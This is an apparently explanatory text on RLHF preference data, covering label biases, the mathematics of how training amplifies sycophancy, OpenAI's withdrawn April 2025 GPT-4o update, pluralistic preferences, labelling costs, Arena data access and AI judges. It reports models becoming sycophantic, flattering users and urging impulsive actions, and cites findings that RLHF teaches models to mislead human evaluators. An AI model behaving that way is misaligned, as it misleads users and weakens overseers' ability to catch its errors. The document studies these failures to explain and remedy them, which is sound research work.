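A confident tone also makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors without seeing the instruction, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The next table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

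| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers found 57% as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in authoritative ones. They had been told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so being able to look up the right answer was not enough for them to catch the errors. The researchers were not blind to their own hypothesis and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to that bias.

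Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, a refusal lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did.

They also found that people preferred longer answers up to the length at which repetition became a problem. Length is a difficult case because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and that controlling for length substantially reorders model rankings based on crowdsourced votes.

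Developers have tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant length biases in every reward model it tested. Several newer models had been trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. These models penalised length instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

### How training amplifies a bias

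A modest bias in the labels can produce a large one in the trained model. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it 20% of the time. If labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.5, and training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 29% at β = 1, and to 97% at β = 0.1.

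Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version, in which agreeing answers need not all have the same reward. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, the best policy's rate of agreement exceeds the reference policy's by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

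with both the covariance and the average taken over the reference policy's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

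How often labellers prefer agreement does not determine the sign of the average gap. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairings of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the tenth, they choose it only 1% of the time, perhaps because it is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine pairings and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.1. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the learned reward slightly favours correction on average, although labellers lean towards agreement in most pairings.

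Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of N samples made sycophantic answers more common as N grew, and on the rest it made them rarer. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it does not trace the differences in scores back to human labels.

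Training can also make a model's errors harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task, while the model did not get better at either. This is a problem for developers who collect new labels after each round of training, because their labellers then miss more of the model's errors.

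### How much of the bias comes from human labels

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model grade how far each response in three human-labelled datasets agreed with a claim by the user, and whether the claim was valid. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries).

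| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

They call this preference weak and find that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's claim is true. That description fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. For invalid claims of the same kind, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the response that agreed less.

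Even a weak preference for agreement could cause problems. Excluding ties, labellers in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of pairs, close to the 62% in the calculation above. If a reward model learned this as a general preference for agreement, strong optimisation could produce a model that agrees almost all the time. A reward model that distinguished true claims from false ones would not have this problem, but the labels alone don't force it to learn that distinction.

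*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning started.

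This evidence bears more on the preference stage than on human labels. GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's preference data, so that part of the experiment did not test the effect of human judgements. Much of the fine-tuning data for these models came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences could have entered that way. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and add that the models they tested are small. Their results make it doubtful that cleaning the preference data would be enough to remove sycophancy, but they do not show that biased labels are harmless. In all three model families, the chosen responses expressed sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

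### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding more user feedback to its training. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update that made the model more sycophantic added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited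 sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A small change in the weights given to the main signal and user feedback can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than an agreeing answer on the main signal but 2 points lower on user feedback. The correction leads by 0.4 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but trails by 0.2 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and strong optimisation then favours agreement.

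OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had much the same blind spot as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

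Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

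The account comes from the company responsible and includes no experiment that removed the thumbs data but kept the other changes. It therefore supports the claim that user feedback contributed, but not any estimate of how much. Thumbs ratings also judge one answer at a time instead of comparing two, though a shared liking for agreement would bias both kinds of judgement.

### Disagreement without a right answer

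Some labels conflict because two careful people want different answers. *Diverging Preferences* lists causes for such conflicts, based on 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

Annotators disagreed about how long a response should be and how it should be organised. The best answer to some requests depended on personal taste, and to others on the user's background and goals. Annotators also often disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, either for safety or because of its own limits. When both responses were refusals, they disagreed about which kind of refusal was better.

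In a dataset with one label per pair, a 60–40 split among labellers over taste looks the same as a clear preference with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A developer who treats the split as noise and corrects for it will train the model to favour the majority's taste more strongly.

### What one reward model does with a split population

Suppose 60% of labellers always pick a brief answer over a detailed one, and the other 40% always pick the detailed one. A single reward model learns that brief answers win 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference policy produces both kinds equally often, the best policy gives brief answers 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. In the second case, the 40% of users who prefer detailed answers almost never get them, even though the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

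The average can also go against the majority. Suppose there is also an answer of medium length, and the 60% rank the answers brief, medium, detailed, while the 40% rank them medium, detailed, brief. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the comparisons are as follows:

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against medium | Wins against detailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
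| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives the medium answer the highest reward because it has the highest average win rate, even though a majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others. Ranking answers by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, shows that ordinary preference learning follows this rule whenever the labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data, such as who the labeller is.

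The medium answer may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this rule, and its result depends on which responses happened to be in the dataset. Without the medium answer, the brief one wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one.

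The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it with expected utility, the average benefit across all contexts, by writing both in the form

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $u(a,z)$ is the utility of response $a$ in hidden context $z$. For expected utility, $g_z$ leaves the utility unchanged. For the Borda count, $g_z$ replaces it with the share of alternatives that have a lower or equal utility in that context. This share cannot exceed 1, so a response that somebody urgently needs counts no more than one that somebody likes slightly better than the rest. In the paper's own example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives their need too little weight.

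Even with just two answers, pooled labels can favour the one with the lower average benefit. Suppose a brief answer is worth 2 points more than a detailed one to 60% of labellers, and the detailed answer is worth 4 points more to the other 40%. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model within each group, the first group picks the brief answer 88% of the time and the second picks it 2% of the time. The brief answer then wins 54% of the pooled comparisons, although the detailed answer is worth 0.4 points more on average. This calculation assumes that a point means the same for both groups, which preference labels cannot establish.

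### Whose preferences the data contains

A single reward model averages over its labellers, so the answers it favours can change with the mix of people who supply the labels. If 60% of a company's crowdworkers prefer brief answers but only 45% of its users do, the trained model will favour brief answers even though most users prefer longer ones.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a model. An anonymous identifier links each later rating to this profile, so researchers can study variation that other datasets average away. The study sought out topics on which people disagree and gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

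A varied group of labellers can still share a bias. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in social situations, compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 of them from PRISM. The preferred responses were significantly more likely to validate the user's feelings and to use indirect language, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

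Community Alignment addresses another limit on preference data, the range of responses people can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, argues from its own experiments that models cannot learn certain preferences at all from data collected in existing ways. A lack of variety among the responses would cause this. If every response to a question about family duties assumes that individual choice comes first, someone who disagrees cannot express that by picking one. This is the coverage problem again, and recruiting more diverse labellers does not solve it unless the responses differ too.

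In Community Alignment, people compare four responses at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 10,964 of its samples in which the user makes a claim and expanded them into the 32,891 pairs behind the result above. They suggest that the dataset's small preference for agreement may reflect its annotators and its more explicit attention to values. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Nearly 70% of the pairs are tied, so Community Alignment may simply contain fewer pairs in which one response is much more agreeable than the other.

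### Better instructions

Clearer instructions can change what labellers pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores from people who had first checked for specific errors with scores from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. But the same crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confident answers, so asking people to look for errors helps only to the extent that they can find them. Correcting a bias that labellers share requires judgements from people with more knowledge, more time or better tools. A few hundred of these judgements may be enough to measure the bias, as in Hosking and colleagues' check, but training on corrected labels would take more.

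Rebalancing existing labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking how agreement relates to preference, separately for valid and invalid claims, and reweighting the data where the relation is wrong. Earlier work on length bias suggests caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Bu and colleagues (2025) found that balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where a longer answer was useful.

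Instructions to labellers can hide real disagreement without resolving it. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% want more detail. If a developer tells every labeller to prefer brief answers, agreement will rise and the split will vanish from the dataset, but 40% of users will still want more detail. That may be the right choice for a safety rule, where a developer wants one standard, but it is harder to defend for matters of taste.

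### Separate reward models for groups

A developer could instead train one reward model on the labels of people who like brief answers and another on the labels of those who like detail. With 100,000 comparisons in total, the smaller group would still have 40,000. The benefit of comparisons grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, which is only 8% lower for 40,000 than for 100,000, so the smaller group would lose little.

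Dividing people more finely, by ten yes-or-no characteristics, creates 1,024 groups and leaves about 98 comparisons for each. In the 2022 over-optimisation experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Sharing data between groups reduces the problem, because people agree about many things and a model only has to learn where they differ. Even so, a group that makes up 2% of PRISM's participants has only 30 people, too few to draw many conclusions about the group as a whole.

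The developer also has to know which group each labeller and each user belongs to, and the right groups may not be obvious. People of the same age and country can disagree about how long a response should be. A reward model for their group then averages over their preferences, just as a reward model for everyone would.

### Personal models

Personalisation fits the model to each user. If a developer already knows that users differ mainly in whether they want brief or detailed answers, a few comparisons per person are enough. If each choice matches the user's real preference 80% of the time, the majority of five choices will match it 94% of the time. Discovering which differences matter requires several judgements from each of many people and a record of who made them, which datasets of anonymous one-off votes don't provide.

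More seriously, a personal model can learn to agree with its user on questions of fact as well as taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a message designed to invite sycophancy, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It also rose when the models had read a conversation with a different person, but fell slightly after a long analytical text, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. The test did not change the models' training. Training on each user's own approval could have a stronger effect, since someone who believes a falsehood may reliably prefer answers that confirm it.

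After the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised more personalisation as part of the remedy, but also reported that memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases. To personalise safely, a developer needs to separate the questions that a user's preference should settle from those it should not. A user's preference labels do not contain that distinction, so it has to come from additional judgements or from a rule the developer sets.

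## What human preference data costs and who can get it

Many remedies for poor preference data require more human judgements, such as fresh labels after each round of training or checks by people with more knowledge and time. These judgements cost money, and the companies that sell them favour large, well-known buyers.

### Buying a dataset

Lambert describes the process of buying preference data in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook. The buyer first needs a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labellers. Vendors have too few labellers to meet demand, so they give priority to customers with big budgets or influential brands. They often discount the first batches to win a customer, but a newcomer may still struggle to get data quickly. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had agreed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.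 He does not name the vendors, so outsiders cannot check this.

The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the labellers, usually a long document that covers priorities and borderline cases. Outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI published its own for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* links to a copy he recovered. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and code, the buyer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead.

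A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with one batch of labels a week. The buyer uses the first batches to correct misunderstandings and expects to discard a larger share of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. To get this improvement, the buyer must be able to train on each batch as it arrives, because the pairs are on-policy and become less useful as the buyer's model changes. A buyer that falls behind has to keep paying for comparisons between responses from a model it does not trust.

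Lambert puts a smaller contract of this kind at about $500,000. If all six batches cost the same and the buyer discards the first two, each usable label costs 50% more than if the buyer had kept them all. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model, and he considers this a normal cost of the work.

### How large the datasets are

Three well-known datasets show how much developers have collected, though each counts something different.

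| Dataset | Size | Public |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | No |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | About 1.4 million comparisons | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | 40,476 samples, each with at least three judgements | Yes |

Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the InstructGPT data contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because all the pairs from one ranking depend on one person's reading of one prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference has the fewest pairs of the three datasets, but it took more than 121,000 judgements to make.

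The table does not show that developers now buy less human data. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows what share of the latest models' preference data was labeled by humans rather than AI. The workforce has grown. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, while Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports from an internal document that some of the company's current projects include more than ten thousand people. They may not all compare responses.

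### Pay and the price of a comparison

There is little evidence on pay. The best figure for general work comes from the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which reports a survey of 160 US data workers by two worker organisations. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Three unpaid hours would lower the median worker's pay to about $13.60 per hour at the computer. The survey covered data work in general, including rating search results, so preference labellers may earn more or less.

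For better-paid work, the evidence is one contractor's account. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users for Project Lily. A contractor in North America earns more than $50 an hour, according to *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian summary of that reporting in Punto Informatico. Mercor, which pays these contractors, calls its workers experts. But much of Project Lily consists of ordinary chats, so the figure is a poor guide to what a doctor or a mathematician would charge.

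Neither figure is a price per comparison. Combined with an assumption about how long a judgement takes, however, they give a rough lower limit.

| Time per judgement | At $15 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1.25 | $4.17 |
| 10 minutes | $2.50 | $8.33 |
| 30 minutes | $7.50 | $25.00 |

If each judgement behind HelpSteer3-Preference took ten minutes, they would have cost about $300,000 in wages at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher one. The vendor's fee, checking and any discarded work would add to these wages.

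On the same assumption, $500,000 in wages buys 200,000 judgements at $15 an hour or 60,000 at $50. The difference matters less than it seems, because the gains in Aouad and colleagues' experiment grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of judgements, which is only 11% higher for 200,000 than for 60,000. Better-paid labellers would be worth the money if they avoided even a few of the errors that lower-paid ones share.

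The Project Lily task also shows why a judgement can take a while. According to Punto Informatico, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises the user's request in a sentence and compares four answers. The contractor then notes at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the intended behaviour, scores each answer from 1 to 7 and explains the choice in writing. Four different scores give six pairwise preferences, so a 20-minute task at $50 an hour would cost about $2.80 per pair. As with InstructGPT's rankings, though, all six pairs come from one person's judgement.

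### Working conditions and the quality of labels

The two worker organisations argue that poor conditions lead to worse AI systems. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The organisations also complain about unclear evaluation standards. Both campaign on behalf of data workers, and a survey of opinions cannot measure how many labels were wrong.

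Time pressure could make labels less accurate. If checking a factual claim takes eight minutes and the labeller has five, the labeller has to judge by what is visible at once, such as tone, length and layout. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone led crowdworkers to miss most factual errors, even though they had been told to look things up. Rushed labellers are likely to rely on the same few cues, so time pressure can add a shared bias as well as random errors. Unclear standards can make labels conflict even when each labeller is consistent, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean brief.

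Some labellers do not give their own honest judgement. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one showed what they said was their own termination letter. Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which OpenAI's contractors are told is unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

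The formula for random flips can be used to estimate the damage. If one labeller in ten chose at random, 5% of the labels on clear pairs would be wrong, and the developer would need about 1.2 times as many labels for the same precision. If one in ten always picked the worse response, 10% would be wrong and the developer would need about 1.6 times as many. A large dataset can make up for either. Labellers who submit a chatbot's verdict as their own may do more harm, because they all add that chatbot's biases to data that the buyer believes to be human. Cox's report is based on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it doesn't show how common any of this is.

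### What is public

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says instead that very few do, and he calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples. NVIDIA published HelpSteer3-Preference with the individual annotators' scores, so Khorasani and colleagues could test one labeller against the others and see what the filter had done. Nobody outside the companies can run that test on the data behind most leading models.

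Preference data stays private partly because a vendor's default terms often forbid the buyer to release it. Lambert points out that this secrecy makes oversight harder. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot see the current labelling instructions or the labels. When a model departs from the published rules, they cannot tell whether the instructions, the labellers or the training went wrong.

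New teams often do without human preference data because of the cost and effort alone. Lambert says that many use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead.

### Who gets the data from Arena

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects comparisons from unpaid users. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated each developer's share of this data from how often its models appeared in two million contests between models. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models as a whole received 61.4%, 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

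One cause is that large companies enter more models, including unreleased ones. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants of their own model instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. At the highest daily rates they observed, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller developer. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

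These shares mostly measure access to prompts. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, but not the vote, which the user casts after reading the answers. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often rely on public data, though they can ask for 20% of the data on their own models, which includes votes. According to its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models and releases only portions to the public.

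Singh and colleagues measured the value of Arena data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9, so the benefit did not extend beyond the kind of prompt found on Arena.

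The experiment shows the value of knowing what users ask, but it used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show what the votes would add in preference training. Arena's prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

Arena objected in a published reply that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the 112% gain is not evidence about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That makes a gain on Arena likely, but they did not measure one.

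Arena also says that open models account for 40.9% of its data, and that the 8.8% figure leaves out models with public weights, such as Llama. The two sides barely disagree about the facts on this point, since Singh and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%.

Arena answers that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. But if only a few companies have dozens of variants to test, those companies still get more access than the rest. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena says it helped test more unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025 than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena has begun selling model comparisons to companies, and Lambert estimates its annualized revenue in 2026 at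 about $100 million.

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposes that Arena release all its data. Smaller developers would gain the most, but every developer could then tailor its models to Arena's prompts. Those prompts are not a fair sample of what people need from a model. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

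### Users as labellers

A company with a popular chatbot can collect its own comparisons from users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know why they asked the question, which a hired labeller can only guess, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. They may also favour answers that agree with them, as OpenAI found when it added user ratings to GPT-4o's training. Lambert credits John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers.

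In Project Lily, users supply the prompts and contractors supply the judgements. A developer without many users has no comparable supply of prompts. The contractors have to be paid, and the users lose some privacy. OpenAI filters the chats for personal information before contractors see them, but Cox reports that the company admits the filter can miss details. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for individual subscribers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

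If users do the judging, the company needs a way to find the careless ones. It cannot easily slip in test questions, because users choose what to ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users will pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless users will pick it about half the time. In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

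$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

Here μ is the rate at which fully attentive users pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an η of 0.5. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a user choosing at random about 25 times, give or take 3.5, which is enough to tell them apart. Over ten comparisons, the expected counts are 7.4 and 5, give or take 1.6, and many users would end up in the wrong group.

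The method requires a value for μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. Without it, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or nearly careless (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, so using free labels still depends on having a small number of trusted ones.

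They tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and careless ones were random. They then used DPO to train one model on everyone's labels and another on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often each beat the untrained model.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | After filtering | Filtering with true attentiveness known |
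|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and a Llama-based 8B model | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B, used twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped despite leaving less data, except when both answers came from the same model and attentive users had no stronger side to prefer.

Real users would be harder to sort, because they differ in taste as well as attention. Suppose the stronger model writes long answers and the weaker one writes short answers. A careful user who likes brevity will often pick the weaker model, so a filter meant to improve data quality would classify that user as careless and remove a minority's preferences. The simulation could not reveal this problem, because the same reward model determined the preferences of all its attentive users.

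### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who can buy both cheap and expensive judgements has to decide how many of each to get. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out the answer for a related problem in statistics. Two AI models have each guessed a value for every item in a collection, such as how polite a written request is. For one unit of money, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For ρ units, a person supplies the true value, which also settles which guess is closer. With $n_t$ true values and $n_p$ comparisons, a budget of $B$ requires

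$$\rho\, n_t + n_p \le B$$

The aim is to estimate a fact about the whole collection, such as how politeness relates to hedging words like "perhaps", as precisely as possible. Dong and colleagues prove that if the share of true values is negligible, the estimate does not converge on the right answer, however many comparisons the budget buys. Whether comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they provide for their cost. The method uses a small, fully labelled set to learn which kind of judgement to collect for each item.

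Their method does not train a language model, so the best split for preference data may be different, but similar reasoning applies to general and expert labellers. Suppose a developer has $100,000, and a general judgement costs $2.50 and an expert one $12.50. If the developer spends everything on general labellers, it gets 40,000 comparisons but has no way to detect errors the labellers share. If it spends $10,000 of the budget on experts instead, they can check 800 of the general labellers' judgements. If the experts disagree with 20% of those, the standard error of the disagreement rate is only 1.4 percentage points. The remaining $90,000 still buys 36,000 general comparisons, and the logarithm of the number of comparisons falls by only 1%.

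Which pairs the experts see also matters. If medical questions make up 1% of the data and the developer picks pairs at random, only about eight of the experts' 800 judgements will be on medical questions, too few for a useful estimate. Reserving 200 of the 800 for medical questions would reduce the standard error there to about 3 points. The rule Zhu and colleagues describe for choosing informative pairs would not necessarily pick these, because it selects pairs whose responses differ in ways the data rarely cover. The data may already include many medical comparisons in which general labellers made the same mistake each time.

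## How AI labels are made and how well they replace human ones

A language model can compare two responses in seconds for a few cents, so a developer who cannot afford human labellers can use a model, called the judge, instead. AI labels go into the same training losses as human labels but contain different errors.

### From two responses to a soft label

A team at Google describes the procedure in detail in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). Their judge was PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. Its prompt contained, in order, instructions, a few worked examples (in some versions), the text to respond to, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token was a 1 or a 2.

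The team did not need the judge to write anything at this point. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", here written $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$P(\text{response 1 is better}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. When the team swapped the two responses, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. To reduce this bias, the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if the judge gives response A a probability of 0.73 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the label gives A a probability of 0.59.

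A label of this kind is called a soft label, because it records a probability instead of a winner. If $p$ is the label and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals $p$, which for a label of 0.59 means a gap of 0.36, so the reward model learns how confident the judge was as well as which response it picked. With a plain label of "A is better", the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap widened.

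Developers can also have the judge reason before it answers. The team asked the judge to explain which response was better, added that explanation to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2".

### How closely the judge matched people

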